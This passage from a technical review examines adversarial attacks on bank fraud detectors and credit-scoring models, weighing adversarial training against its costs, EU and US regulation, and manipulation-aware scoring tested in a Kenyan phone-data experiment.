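| Logistic regression | 256 → 63 | 316 → 87 | 673 → 295 |
| Neural network | 267 → 114 | 276 → 97 | 502 → 326 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 53 → 49 | 57 → 25 | 274 → 207 |

The results support the 100% reduction mentioned in the paper's abstract, but only for XGBoost and, under one strategy, the random forest, against thieves with limited knowledge. The random forest with an anomaly detector barely improved in the black-box tests. Under the cautious strategy, the amount stolen from customers rose by 32%, from €46,622 to €61,491.

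Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that removes unusual records from the training data. It had no consistent effect, but average thefts still changed by between −32% and +46%, which they attribute to the random choice of victims. The 35% reduction for the neural network in the white-box tests is only slightly larger than that 32% drop, so it isn't clear evidence of a benefit. The reductions of over 80% for XGBoost and the random forest against less informed thieves are large enough to be clear evidence.

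Standard adversarial training had little benefit. Training the neural network on FGSM examples raised average thefts by 13% in the black-box tests and lowered them by 4% in the gray-box tests and 6% in the white-box tests. FGSM changes the computed features directly, so its examples probably look very different from the features of a transfer that imitates a customer. This comparison is the best evidence in fraud detection that the choice of training examples matters more than the decision to use adversarial training.

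The white-box tests were partly adaptive. The thief checked each transfer against an exact copy of the defended model, so the bank still caught no thieves in these tests. Losses fell because the thief found fewer transfers that the model would accept. But the thief's rules for choosing amounts and times stayed the same, and the researchers leave attacks designed around the defence for future work. *AdvBench*, a later thesis by Biarese from the same group, presents a framework for evaluating attacks on fraud detectors, which could make such tests easier to run.

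Other choices probably make the defence look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers decided how many artificial frauds to add by testing the models on transfers from their own earlier white-box attacks. A bank facing its first such thief wouldn't have those transfers. They also assume that the thief uses a different device from the customer. If malware makes the transfer from the customer's own device, the connection details don't change, and one of the signs that the training emphasises disappears.

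The simulation probably exaggerates the losses too. In it, a customer is protected only after the model flags a fraud, but over two months many people would notice missing money and tell their bank. The bank would then block the account and could correct the label. A bank that waits for customers' complaints before adding recent transfers to its training data would also train on fewer mislabelled frauds, whether or not it uses adversarial training.

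Even before the defence was applied, the detectors flagged an unusually high share of genuine transfers, between 4.4 and 9.4%. The defence increased these false alarms by 13 to 83%, depending on the model. Few banks could investigate that many alerts, and it is unclear how much of the defence's benefit would remain if the threshold were set to flag fewer transfers.

### Attacks on public card data

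Research on public card data is easier to repeat, but its attacks are often less realistic. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, August 2025) tested a framework for attacking card-fraud models on 284,807 European payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. An FGSM attack reduced a logistic regression's fraud detection rate from 92% to 56%. A random forest also missed 34 of the 36 altered frauds that had fooled the logistic regression.

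The 94% transfer rate covers only frauds that had already fooled one model. Carminati and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they tested gradient attacks on computed bank features. A simple gradient method succeeded 99.3% of the time but had a transfer rate of only 16.1%. The 94% and 16.1% rates aren't directly comparable, because the data and the size of the changes differ.

The larger problem with the card attack is that it may not be feasible. To protect customers' privacy, the data's publishers replaced most of the original fields with 28 numbers that each combine several fields. In Fok and colleagues' example, FGSM changed all 28 by 2.2, while the amount changed only from 19.73 to 17.53. There is no way to tell whether any real payment would produce those 28 numbers, and a fraudster couldn't set them directly.

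The attack also seems to have a technical fault. The share of frauds caught stayed at 56% as ε rose above 2.2. In a logistic regression, raising ε lowers a fraud's logit at a constant rate, so a large enough ε should hide every fraud. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may make the altered frauds unrealistic, but that wouldn't stop this kind of model from misclassifying them. Rounding is a more likely cause. If the computer rounds a fraud's estimated probability to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. The 56% may therefore understate how vulnerable the model is to changes in its inputs, even though real fraudsters couldn't make those changes.

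Unlike the framework, Kapdi's (2026) master's project at San José State University, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, tests a defence. Kapdi trained five kinds of model on the IEEE-CIS payments and subjected them to ten types of attack. Performance collapsed under the attacks, but training based on TRADES, which penalises changes in the model's predictions, significantly improved robustness.

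Ten attacks make a broader test than most studies attempt, but what the attacks can change matters more than how many there are. On the same payments, FraudBench's attack had very little effect once it could no longer edit the platform's own risk features. A bank would therefore learn little about real fraudsters from a model's collapse under unrestricted attacks, or from its recovery. Standard TRADES also needs gradients, so it suits three of the five models (logistic regression and the two neural networks) but not the random forest or XGBoost.

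*Adversarial Training–Based Deep Imbalanced Learning* combines adversarial training with methods for learning from rare cases. On seven real financial datasets, the combined method outperformed other methods for rare cases and was more resilient under attack. The combination makes sense for fraud detection because a model trained on few frauds may be both inaccurate and easy to fool.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more realistic attacker, which uses reinforcement learning to find out which payments get through. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from the rewards its choices bring. The attack needs much less knowledge of the bank's system than earlier methods, and it was effective on three datasets and against two fraud detectors. It automates the kind of probing with stolen cards that Lunghi and colleagues described in 2023.

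### Models that read transaction sequences

Some newer models process a customer's transactions in order, as a language model processes words, instead of relying on totals and averages. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked such models in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, using data from three large financial institutions. The models predicted a customer's age group, whether the customer would leave, or whether a borrower would default. None predicted fraud, but a fraud model could use the same kind of data.

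Some attacks replaced past transactions, which a customer can't do. Others added new transactions to the end of the sequence, so anyone could carry them out by making a few purchases. The purchases could be small because the models relied mostly on the type of shop.

The table shows results for the default model, whose sequences averaged 268 transactions. The attacker used a substitute model of the same network type, trained on other customers. Some attacks followed the gradient, while others used a language model trained on transactions to suggest plausible ones. The last column shows how accurately a separate model distinguished altered sequences from real ones. Guessing would score 50%.

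| Attack | Transactions changed or added | Predictions left unchanged | Accuracy of the separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, using the language model | 5.7 | 78% | 42% |
| Add, using the language model | 6 | 73% | 99% |
| Replace, using the gradient | 8.4 | 67% | 95% |
| Add, using the gradient | 6 | 44% | 100% |

Adding six purchases changed more than half of the predictions. The attacker's knowledge of the bank's model mattered more here than in the Milan experiments. The same attack changed 86% of predictions when the attacker had the bank's own model, but 36% in a test where the attacker's substitute model was a different type of network. These figures include good borrowers whom the attack made look risky, so they overstate what dishonest applicants could gain.

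Adversarial training worked against most of the attacks, but the one that replaced transactions with the language model's suggestions still succeeded to some extent afterward. That attack was also the hardest to detect because its transactions looked ordinary. On one of the age datasets, training the model further with about 15,000 added adversarial examples made it robust to a particular attack.

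That attack requires changing a customer's past transactions. The feasible attacks instead add transactions at the end, and the separate detector recognised those with at least 97% accuracy on all four datasets. But Fursov and colleagues trained the detector on the same kinds of attack they tested it on. They don't report an adaptive attack that tries to fool the main model and the detector together, so the detector's accuracy may fall once attackers know about it.

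*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) studies fraud detection using more than three million purchases by over 500,000 customers of an online shopping platform. Its detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of ten purchases and flags those it reconstructs badly. The detector missed between 92% and 98% of the frauds crafted to deceive it.

A score computed from the simulated frauds predicts which customers the detector protects worst. With crafted frauds, a thief who chose victims by this score stole 30% more than one who chose at random. The platform can use the score to require a second login check or set a stricter threshold for the most exposed customers. Unlike adversarial training, this leaves the fraud model unchanged, and it could help protect customers whose spending is so varied that almost any fraud looks normal.

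## Costs to accuracy, calibration, applicants and the bank

Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on unaltered records, because the features people can falsify are often useful for prediction. For example, a borrower close to their card limit is more likely to default. A model that relies less on card utilisation is harder to cheat, but it also makes less use of what honest applicants report.

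### How much performance the model gives up

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two unrelated features. Past arrears come from a credit bureau, and the average defaulter is 0.6 standard deviations worse on them than the average good borrower. Applicants report their own card utilisation, where the gap is 0.8. If both features follow bell curves with the same spread in each group, and the score gives them weights *a* and *u*, then

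separation = (0.6*a* + 0.8*u*) / √(*a*² + *u*²)

ROC AUC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The best weights are in proportion to the gaps, 0.6 and 0.8. Now suppose every defaulter understates card utilisation by half a standard deviation, which cuts that gap from 0.8 to 0.3.

| Weight on card utilisation | ROC AUC, honest applications | ROC AUC, all defaulters lie |
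|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.760 | 0.664 |
| Three-quarters | 0.758 | 0.674 |
| Half | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| None | 0.664 | 0.664 |

When defaulters lie, the full-weight model does no better than a model that ignores card utilisation. Dropping the feature removes the weakness but lowers performance on honest applications by almost 0.1. Cutting its weight by a quarter lowers that performance by only 0.002 and recovers 0.010 under attack. The first reductions do little harm because small changes near the best weights hardly affect the ranking, so mild adversarial training may be a better choice than the strongest version.

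In experiments, adversarial training lowered the Twente models' clean ROC AUC by at most 0.006, while Feedzai's fraud models lost 4 to 7% of their clean score. Clean performance can improve if the ordinary model had overfitted its training data. Melo and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training could save money, because a model that withstands new tactics may need expensive retraining less often.

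### The break-even share

Suppose the robust model catches *c* percentage points fewer of the ordinary frauds and *g* points more of the manipulated ones. If *q* is the share of frauds that are manipulated, the robust model catches more fraud overall when

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *c*, which is the same as *q* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

A robust model that loses 5 percentage points of recall on ordinary fraud and gains 25 on manipulated fraud breaks even when one in six frauds (5/30) is manipulated. For example, if 100 of 600 frauds are manipulated, the model misses 25 more of the 500 ordinary ones and catches 25 more of the manipulated ones.

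The formula also works for ROC AUC if only defaulters lie. In the example above, the three-quarters model is the better choice if more than 19% of defaulters lie in this way, and the half-weight model only if more than 43% do. The break-even share therefore depends on the robust model, and a bank that finds the share too high could try a milder model before giving up on the method.

Counting frauds ignores how much money is lost to each one. If a manipulated fraud costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes *c* / (*c* + *kg*). With *k* = 3, the share falls from one in six to about one in 16.

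False alarms, by contrast, raise the break-even share. Suppose the robust model flags 1,000 more honest payments, each costing the bank €10, and each of the 600 frauds would cost €500 if missed. The false alarms cost €10,000, as much as missing another 3.3% of the frauds, so the break-even share rises from 17% to (5 + 3.3) / 30, or 28%. The simple formula holds only when both models have the same false-positive rate.

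*q* is the hardest number to estimate. It should count only manipulations about as effective as those in the test, and most people who lie are probably less skilled at finding effective manipulations than a search algorithm. It also changes over time. A weakness that almost nobody exploits this year could be widely exploited once someone sells instructions, so a bank might reasonably adopt a robust model slightly before it breaks even.

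### Predicted default rates that are too high

A lender also uses estimated default risks to set interest rates and provisions, the money it puts aside for expected losses. Adding altered defaults to the training data can raise these estimates.

In the earlier example of 1,000 loans with 200 defaults, but without class weights, adding an altered copy of each default doubles the odds of default in the data from 1:4 to 1:2. When the alterations are small, a model trained on this data roughly doubles the odds for every applicant. It would give someone with a true default risk of 5% (odds of 1:19) a predicted risk of about 9.5% (odds of 2:19). With larger alterations, more of the increase falls on honest applicants whose figures look as good as the falsified ones.

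On a one-year loan of €10,000 where the lender would lose 60% after a default, the expected loss rises from €300 to €571. To cover the increase, the lender would have to charge about 2.7 percentage points more interest, and good borrowers might go elsewhere. On €100 million of such loans, provisions would rise from €3.0 million to €5.7 million. A lender that kept its 5% cut-off would refuse anyone with a true default risk above about 2.6%.

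The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on clean loans that it hasn't trained on. A common method fits two numbers, *A* and *B*, so that

corrected logit = *A* + *B* × original logit

gives risks that match the actual default rates. In the example, *A* is −ln 2, or about −0.69, and *B* is 1, which brings the 9.5% back to 5%. As long as *B* is positive, the ranking of applicants doesn't change, so ROC AUC stays the same both with and without an attack.

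Recalibration changes who gets a loan at a fixed cut-off. If the robust model caught more dishonest defaulters partly because it predicted a higher risk for everyone, recalibration removes that part of the benefit. The bank should therefore recalibrate both models before calculating the break-even share.

A bank should also check the formula for the cut-off, because Baviskar gives it with the two costs swapped. For a lender that gains €500 from a good loan and loses €9,500 on a bad one, the swapped formula would set the cut-off at a default risk of 95% instead of 5%. The error did not necessarily affect the experiments, because the software finds the lowest-cost cut-off by trying many values.

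Adversarial training doesn't always harm calibration, and in Baviskar's experiment it reduced calibration error under attack. Replacing defaults with altered copies, instead of adding the copies, avoids most of the shift.

Recalibrated risk estimates rely on future borrowers lying about as often and as effectively as past ones did, because some clean loans already contain lies that nobody noticed. If lying becomes more common, the estimates will be too low.

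### Computing time

For a neural network, adversarial training time depends mainly on the number of attack steps. An ordinary update needs one gradient calculation per record, and each step of an attack such as PGD needs another. If the program replaces a share *s* of the records with altered versions and uses *K* attack steps, training takes about 1 + *s* × *K* times as long as usual.

| Attack steps per update | 20% of records attacked | All records attacked |
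|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 3 times | 11 times |
| 40 | 9 times | 41 times |

With the ten steps that Baviskar uses, adversarial training takes about 12 times as long as ordinary training if every record stays in the batch alongside its altered copy. But the network is small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. If ordinary training took two minutes, adversarial training would take 24, which would be practical for any bank. Baviskar also tried training with random noise, which takes less computation. It gave some protection, but consistently less than PGD.

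Choosing the settings requires many training runs. Trying every combination of five budgets, four shares of adversarial examples and three random starting points takes 60 runs. If each takes three times as long as usual, the search uses as much computing time as 180 ordinary runs. The finished model is no larger than an ordinary one, so scoring a payment takes no longer.

For boosted trees, the amount of computation depends on how many altered versions the search has to score. If the 34 million payments in the Feedzai study were spread evenly over its 20 weeks, the ten weeks of training data held about 204,000 frauds. Attacking 5% of them with 500 guesses each would require about 5 million scores per round. Checking progress would require more, roughly 41 million scores, because the procedure attacks all of the roughly 82,000 frauds in the validation data. A bank could avoid most of this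 computation by attacking a random sample of the validation frauds.

For every guess, the program must also update the features based on the card's history, which adds computation even if it only estimates some of them.

Staff time may still cost the bank more than computing. Staff have to decide which fields applicants can change, estimate what it would cost an applicant to falsify each one, write the rules for a valid record, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

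### Paying off a card or hiding the balance

Suppose two applicants each owe €3,000 on a card with a €6,000 limit. One repays €600 before applying. The other repays nothing and falsely reports a balance of €2,400. If the lender doesn't check, both applications show card utilisation of 40%, and the model has to treat them the same. Training that makes the model's score respond less to the false balance therefore also makes it respond less to the real repayment.

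Making a model more robust affects recourse, meaning what a refused applicant must change to be accepted. The more robust version of the small credit model from earlier sections puts half as much weight on the debt ratio and card utilisation. Both versions give the example borrower a default risk of 55%, so a lender with a 50% cut-off refuses the loan either way. To be accepted, the borrower must repay just over €400 of the card balance under the ordinary model and just over €800 under the robust one.

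Under the robust model, some applicants can no longer get approved by paying off debt. For a borrower with the same debts but a worse record, with past arrears of 0.5, both models estimate a risk of 86%. Under the ordinary model, this borrower can get approved by clearing the card and cutting the debt ratio from 0.4 to just below 0.25. Under the robust model, clearing the card and every other debt still leaves a risk of 66%, so the borrower can only wait for the arrears to disappear from the credit record.

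A supporter of adversarial training could reply that not every reduction in card debt deserves a reward. Someone who borrows from a friend to clear a card for a week reports a true balance but is no safer to lend to. Honest applicants are also worse off if the lender responds to losses from other people's lies by raising interest rates or tightening its cut-off.

A better answer is to verify the balance, for example with a credit bureau. The mask can then exclude the balance from the attack, and the model can keep giving it full weight. A lender that can verify only some balances could use separate features for verified balances and self-reported ones. A real repayment would then count in full once the bureau reported it. The conflict remains for information that nobody can verify cheaply.

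Advice on recourse can also help people cheat. Some tools show applicants how specific answers may influence their chance of approval, and the European Commission generally places such tools outside the AI Act's high-risk category. These tools can help applicants decide which debt to repay, but they also give dishonest applicants the feedback needed for a black-box attack, free of charge and without risking a refusal on file. Lenders could limit this feedback to fields they verify.

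### Unequal errors between groups

Relying less on stated figures may mainly harm applicants with little else in their files, such as young adults and recent immigrants. Suppose two applicants both have a debt ratio and card utilisation of 0.1. One has a long credit history with arrears of 0. The other has no history, so the lender uses the average arrears value of 0.3.

| Applicant | Risk, ordinary model | Risk, robust model |
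|---|---|---|
| Long, clean history | 12% | 25% |
| No history | 31% | 52% |

With a 50% cut-off, the robust model refuses the applicant with no history, whom the ordinary model would have approved. Low debts were the main evidence in that applicant's favour, and the robust model gives them half the weight. Recalibration would raise or lower both estimates together, but it wouldn't restore the weight given to low debts.

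Baviskar found, without giving figures, that attacks widened the gaps in predicted risk and error rates between sensitive groups. This finding concerns the attacks, not adversarial training. Adversarial training could narrow those gaps by making the attacks less effective, or widen them as in the example. A lender has to measure the effect on its own applicants.

Comparisons between the models are less precise for small groups. If a group has 200 good borrowers and the ordinary model refuses 12% of them, that rate has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Scoring the same people with both models and counting the decisions that change gives a more precise comparison. If ten borrowers go from approval to refusal and two go from refusal to approval, the refusal rate rises by four points, with a standard error of about 1.7. With separate samples for the two models, the standard error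 would be about 3.5, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

Lenders often lack data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes checking for bias somewhat easier. The original act let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems (deployers) and to other AI systems. Such processing is still an exception, allowed only when strictly necessary.

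If the robust model rejects more good borrowers in one group, the lender could let those applicants verify more of what they report, for example by sharing bank-account records. It could also train against a milder attack, but the model would then be somewhat less robust.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some protection against manipulated inputs in credit scoring, though not adversarial training specifically. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A consumer credit model is therefore covered, but a separate card-fraud model isn't.

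In the European Commission's examples, a score that a credit agency shares with lenders counts as high-risk even though the agency doesn't make the final decision. A system that only monitors credit exposures after the bank has granted the loans doesn't count as high-risk.

The boundary between credit scoring and fraud detection is less clear. In June 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) was still asking how far the fraud exception goes. According to another law firm, William Fry, the Commission's guidelines treat a system with a broad purpose as high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is high-risk. A lender therefore probably can't avoid the rules by putting a fraud check and a credit score in the same system. Training a credit model to resist false incomes also doesn't make it a fraud detector, since its purpose is still to assess creditworthiness.

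The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not specify a method, attack size or pass mark, so verifying incomes or limiting repeated applications might satisfy it as well as adversarial training does, or better.

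It is also unclear whether an applicant who lies on a form is an "unauthorised third party", since the lender invited the application but not the false information. The explicit reference to inputs designed to cause mistakes suggests that a cautious lender should assume the duty covers this case.

Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. Article 15 leaves much of the detail to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is to encourage. Until these exist, a lender has to justify its own attack budget.

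Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A bank that buys a robust credit model should therefore learn how accurate it is on clean data, but the article doesn't explicitly require a similar figure for performance under attack.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. The duties will cover a credit model in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

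That could discourage some improvements. If a bank adds adversarial training to an old credit model in 2028, a regulator might treat the change as significant and apply the full set of duties. Ordinary retraining on newer loans seems less likely to be treated as significant. A bank that expects to want a more robust model therefore has a reason to introduce it before the deadline, though avoiding the rules would be a poor reason to rush testing.

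### US model-risk guidance

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their main guidance on bank models, which had applied since 2011, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

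The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to both credit scores and fraud detectors, but it doesn't mention adversarial training. It isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

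The guidance still describes what a bank would normally do before adopting a robust model. Developers test the model on data from other periods and compare alternative assumptions. Independent experts with enough authority to force changes then challenge the design, usually before the model is first used. For adversarial training, they should at least question the list of mutable features, the attack budget, the share of altered records and the break-even calculation. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with real outcomes and considers recalibrating or rebuilding it if the gap between them grows.

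Models bought from a supplier are harder to check. Under the guidance, validation is still important even though a supplier may not share its code or data. Without access to the model's gradients, a bank can attack the model only by submitting records and observing the scores, which may miss weaknesses. The bank could ask the supplier to run a white-box test and share the full settings.

Such general rules are common internationally. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) found that most financial authorities hadn't issued separate rules on AI, because existing rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already covered the main themes.

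### Reasons for refusal

Lenders must also be able to explain their decisions. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, and the lender can't just say that the score was too low. In the EU, data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. Adversarial training can change the reasons a lender gives, though neither duty requires lenders to use it.

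A common way to find the main reason for a refusal is to compare the applicant with a typical approved borrower and see which feature adds most to the risk. Suppose the typical borrower has feature values of (0.2, 0.2, 0) and the refused applicant has (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). The ordinary and robust versions of the small model both give this applicant a risk of 65%, but for different reasons.

| Feature | Added to the logit, ordinary model | Added to the logit, robust model |
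|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Card utilisation | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Past arrears | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ordinary model's main reason is card utilisation, which the applicant can reduce within weeks, while the robust model's is past arrears, which the applicant can't change. Both reasons accurately describe the models, but the second is much less useful to the applicant.

Manipulation can distort the reasons too. Baviskar used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, and found that attacks changed which features seemed to matter even when ROC AUC stayed within a few percentage points of its value on clean data. Baviskar proposes monitoring these changes as an early warning of manipulation but doesn't report how large they were. A lender would need to know how much the explanations vary in an ordinary month, since a change in the economy or in the mix of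 applicants could also affect them.

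## Manipulation that the training examples do not cover

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on the inputs that the training attacks altered, but does nothing to reduce its reliance on the others. In the small credit model, it halves the weights on the debt ratio and card utilisation but leaves the weight on past arrears at 4. A defaulter with arrears of 0.5 who applies under a name with a clean record therefore lowers the logit by 2.0, with or without adversarial training.

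Training on one kind of change also may not help a model handle another. Credit models trained on gradient attacks, for example, became no better at handling random noise. A bank could train on more kinds of attack, but Lunghi and colleagues warn that this can be cumbersome. Extra examples are worth adding only if they resemble something people do and the model's inputs can distinguish them from honest records.

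### Invented people and stolen accounts

Some fraudsters apply for credit as a person who doesn't exist. Their applications aren't altered versions of honest ones, so an attack that slightly alters records of past defaults is unlikely to produce anything similar. A bank could add simulated or previously discovered fake applicants to its training data. The model might then detect signs such as a phone number that several applicants share, but only if its inputs include them.

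Suppose 1,000 applications have identical values in every field the model reads. Real people submitted 950 of them, and 4% of those people (38) will default. The other 50 come from invented people who will never repay. The best estimate of default risk for each application is 8.8%, however the model is trained. A lender with a 5% cut-off would refuse all 1,000, including the 912 who would repay. By checking identities, it could reject the 50 fakes and lend to the rest.

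A thief who takes over a customer's account can copy the customer's usual amounts and times. Lunghi and colleagues call this a mimicry attack. Training on a wider range of examples can help, as it did for XGBoost in the Milan simulation. To prepare for malware on the customer's own device, a bank could add examples that change only the recipient. But honest customers often pay new recipients, so adding these examples would probably cause many more false alarms.

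### Scam payments and new tactics

In other scams, the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money, for example by posing as the bank, so the device, password and location are genuine. If the bank makes copies of honest payments to new recipients and labels the copies as fraud, nearly identical records will have opposite labels, and the model will mostly learn to flag every payment to a new recipient.

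Information about the receiving account, such as its age and how many strangers have paid it that day, would be more useful. With those inputs, the model could learn from simulated scams which combinations are suspicious. The bank would also need reliable labels, since a victim may take weeks to notice the scam and the payment looks genuine until then.

A tactic that appears after training may still fall within the trained range. A new way to forge payslips still produces a higher stated income, so training against inflated incomes should help if the amounts are similar. A new way to remove arrears from a credit file would fall outside that range, because it changes a feature that the mask had frozen. A bank could estimate how well a model handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving one kind of attack out of training, testing the model on it, and repeating this for each kind.

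### Predicting how people will respond

Strategic classification is an alternative in which the lender predicts how applicants will respond to each possible scoring rule, then chooses the rule that works best after they have responded. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, credit Hardt et al. (2016) with early work on the problem. Hardt et al. proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost.

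Björkegren and colleagues use a simple version. Suppose a rule pays a person β for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by *d* units costs the person ½*cd*². The person keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so

*d* = β / *c*, and the gain in the score is β × *d* = β² / *c*.

Halving the weight β cuts the gain from manipulation to a quarter, because people also manipulate less when they gain less from it. In adversarial training with a fixed budget ε, the gain is ε × |β|, so halving the weight only halves the gain.

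If everyone responded equally, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no accuracy. The harm comes from differences between people, because a high score may then indicate a good borrower or merely a skilled manipulator. Manipulation can even improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are the ones the lender wants. With *y* for the correct decision and *x* for a person's natural behaviour, the method chooses α and β to minimise the average of

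(*y* − α − β(*x* + β / *c*))².

### The Kenyan experiment

In a study forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, Björkegren and colleagues tested this method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled Kenya's "digital credit" apps, which base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid participants based on what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

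The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, though not the content of calls or messages. Participants received a small payment for uploading their data each week, plus any earnings from a randomly assigned challenge. There were three types:

- **Control:** a fixed payment, whatever the person did. These weeks showed people's natural behaviour.
- **Simple:** a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Some challenges deducted money instead.
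- **Complex:** up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the person was, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw the exact formula and an earnings calculator, while others knew only the goal.

The simple challenges revealed the manipulation costs, because a larger response to the same payment means a lower *c*. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

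The researchers then compared a manipulation-aware rule with LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. They limited each rule to three features so that participants could understand it. The table shows the two rules for predicting income and the weekly change that β / *c* implies for a typical participant.

| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Implied change | Manipulation-aware rule, cents per action | Implied change |
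|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | +1.3 | 0.542 | +1.1 |

The manipulation-aware rule puts much less weight on sent texts, which are easy to change, but keeps most of the weight on calls. The next table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, measured as root mean squared error, for all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict.

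| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's forecast if people know the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the manipulation-aware version had an 11% smaller error than the ordinary one. Compared with the secret ordinary rule, the error was 23% higher for the disclosed ordinary rule and 9.3% higher for the disclosed manipulation-aware rule. When both rules were secret, the difference between them was small enough to be chance. For income alone, the disclosed rules had errors of $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could also be chance.

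The predicted error for the ordinary rule was $7.78, far above the actual error of $4.64. The estimated costs were therefore good enough to choose a better rule but not to forecast losses. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the method would help a credit model with strong predictors.

### What the method requires

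Like adversarial training, this method evaluates a model on altered records whose true outcomes stay the same, and it usually reduces the weight on features that are easy to change. But it also requires estimates of how hard each change is to make, how that difficulty varies between people, and how much people know about the scoring rule. To measure this difficulty as in Kenya, a lender would have to randomly vary its scoring rule among real applicants, which could be expensive and hard to justify to those it refused.

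Estimating the costs of manipulation from people's predictions is cheaper than measuring those costs directly. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) asked 177 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers correlated with the measured costs at 0.75 but were too low.

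The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), tests rules that use survey answers to estimate the costs of manipulation. When the rule was disclosed, the forecast error for income was $3.88 with the ordinary rule, $3.64 with costs estimated from the survey and $3.59 with costs measured from behaviour. The survey estimates did not improve forecasts of intelligence. A survey may be a reasonable start, but the lender should check its results against real behaviour.

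Most loan applicants apply only once, whereas the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks. When Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly sampled one incentivised week per person, the average cost estimates almost exactly matched the full results. A lender with only one such sample would get noisier estimates than this average.

Like adversarial training, the method accounts only for changes that the researchers have modelled. It cannot predict how an invented applicant would respond, because such an applicant has no natural behaviour on which to base a prediction.

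### Controls that work alongside training

If a lender verifies a stated figure, the model can keep giving it full weight. In the earlier two-feature example, verifying card utilisation would restore ROC AUC to 0.760, whereas changing the weights could raise it only to about 0.68.

Evidence suggests that people distort answers that affect their benefits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey to appear poorer.

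Checking every applicant may cost too much, but the lender can use the attack calculation to choose whom to check. In the ordinary small model with a 50% cut-off, only approved applicants with an estimated risk between 38% and 50% could have been approved because they understated their debt ratio and card utilisation by 0.1 each. Larger understatements would widen this range.

A lender can drop a feature it can't verify, but this discards all the feature's information. It can instead reduce the feature's weight. The Kenyan rule for income kept just over a quarter of the original weight on sent texts, even though they were the easiest behaviour to change. The lender can also cap the feature. If stated income counts only up to €40,000, someone who earns €28,000 gains nothing extra by claiming more than that, but an honest applicant with €60,000 gets no credit for the last €20,000. Unlike the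 clipping in FraudBench, the cap has to affect ordinary values.

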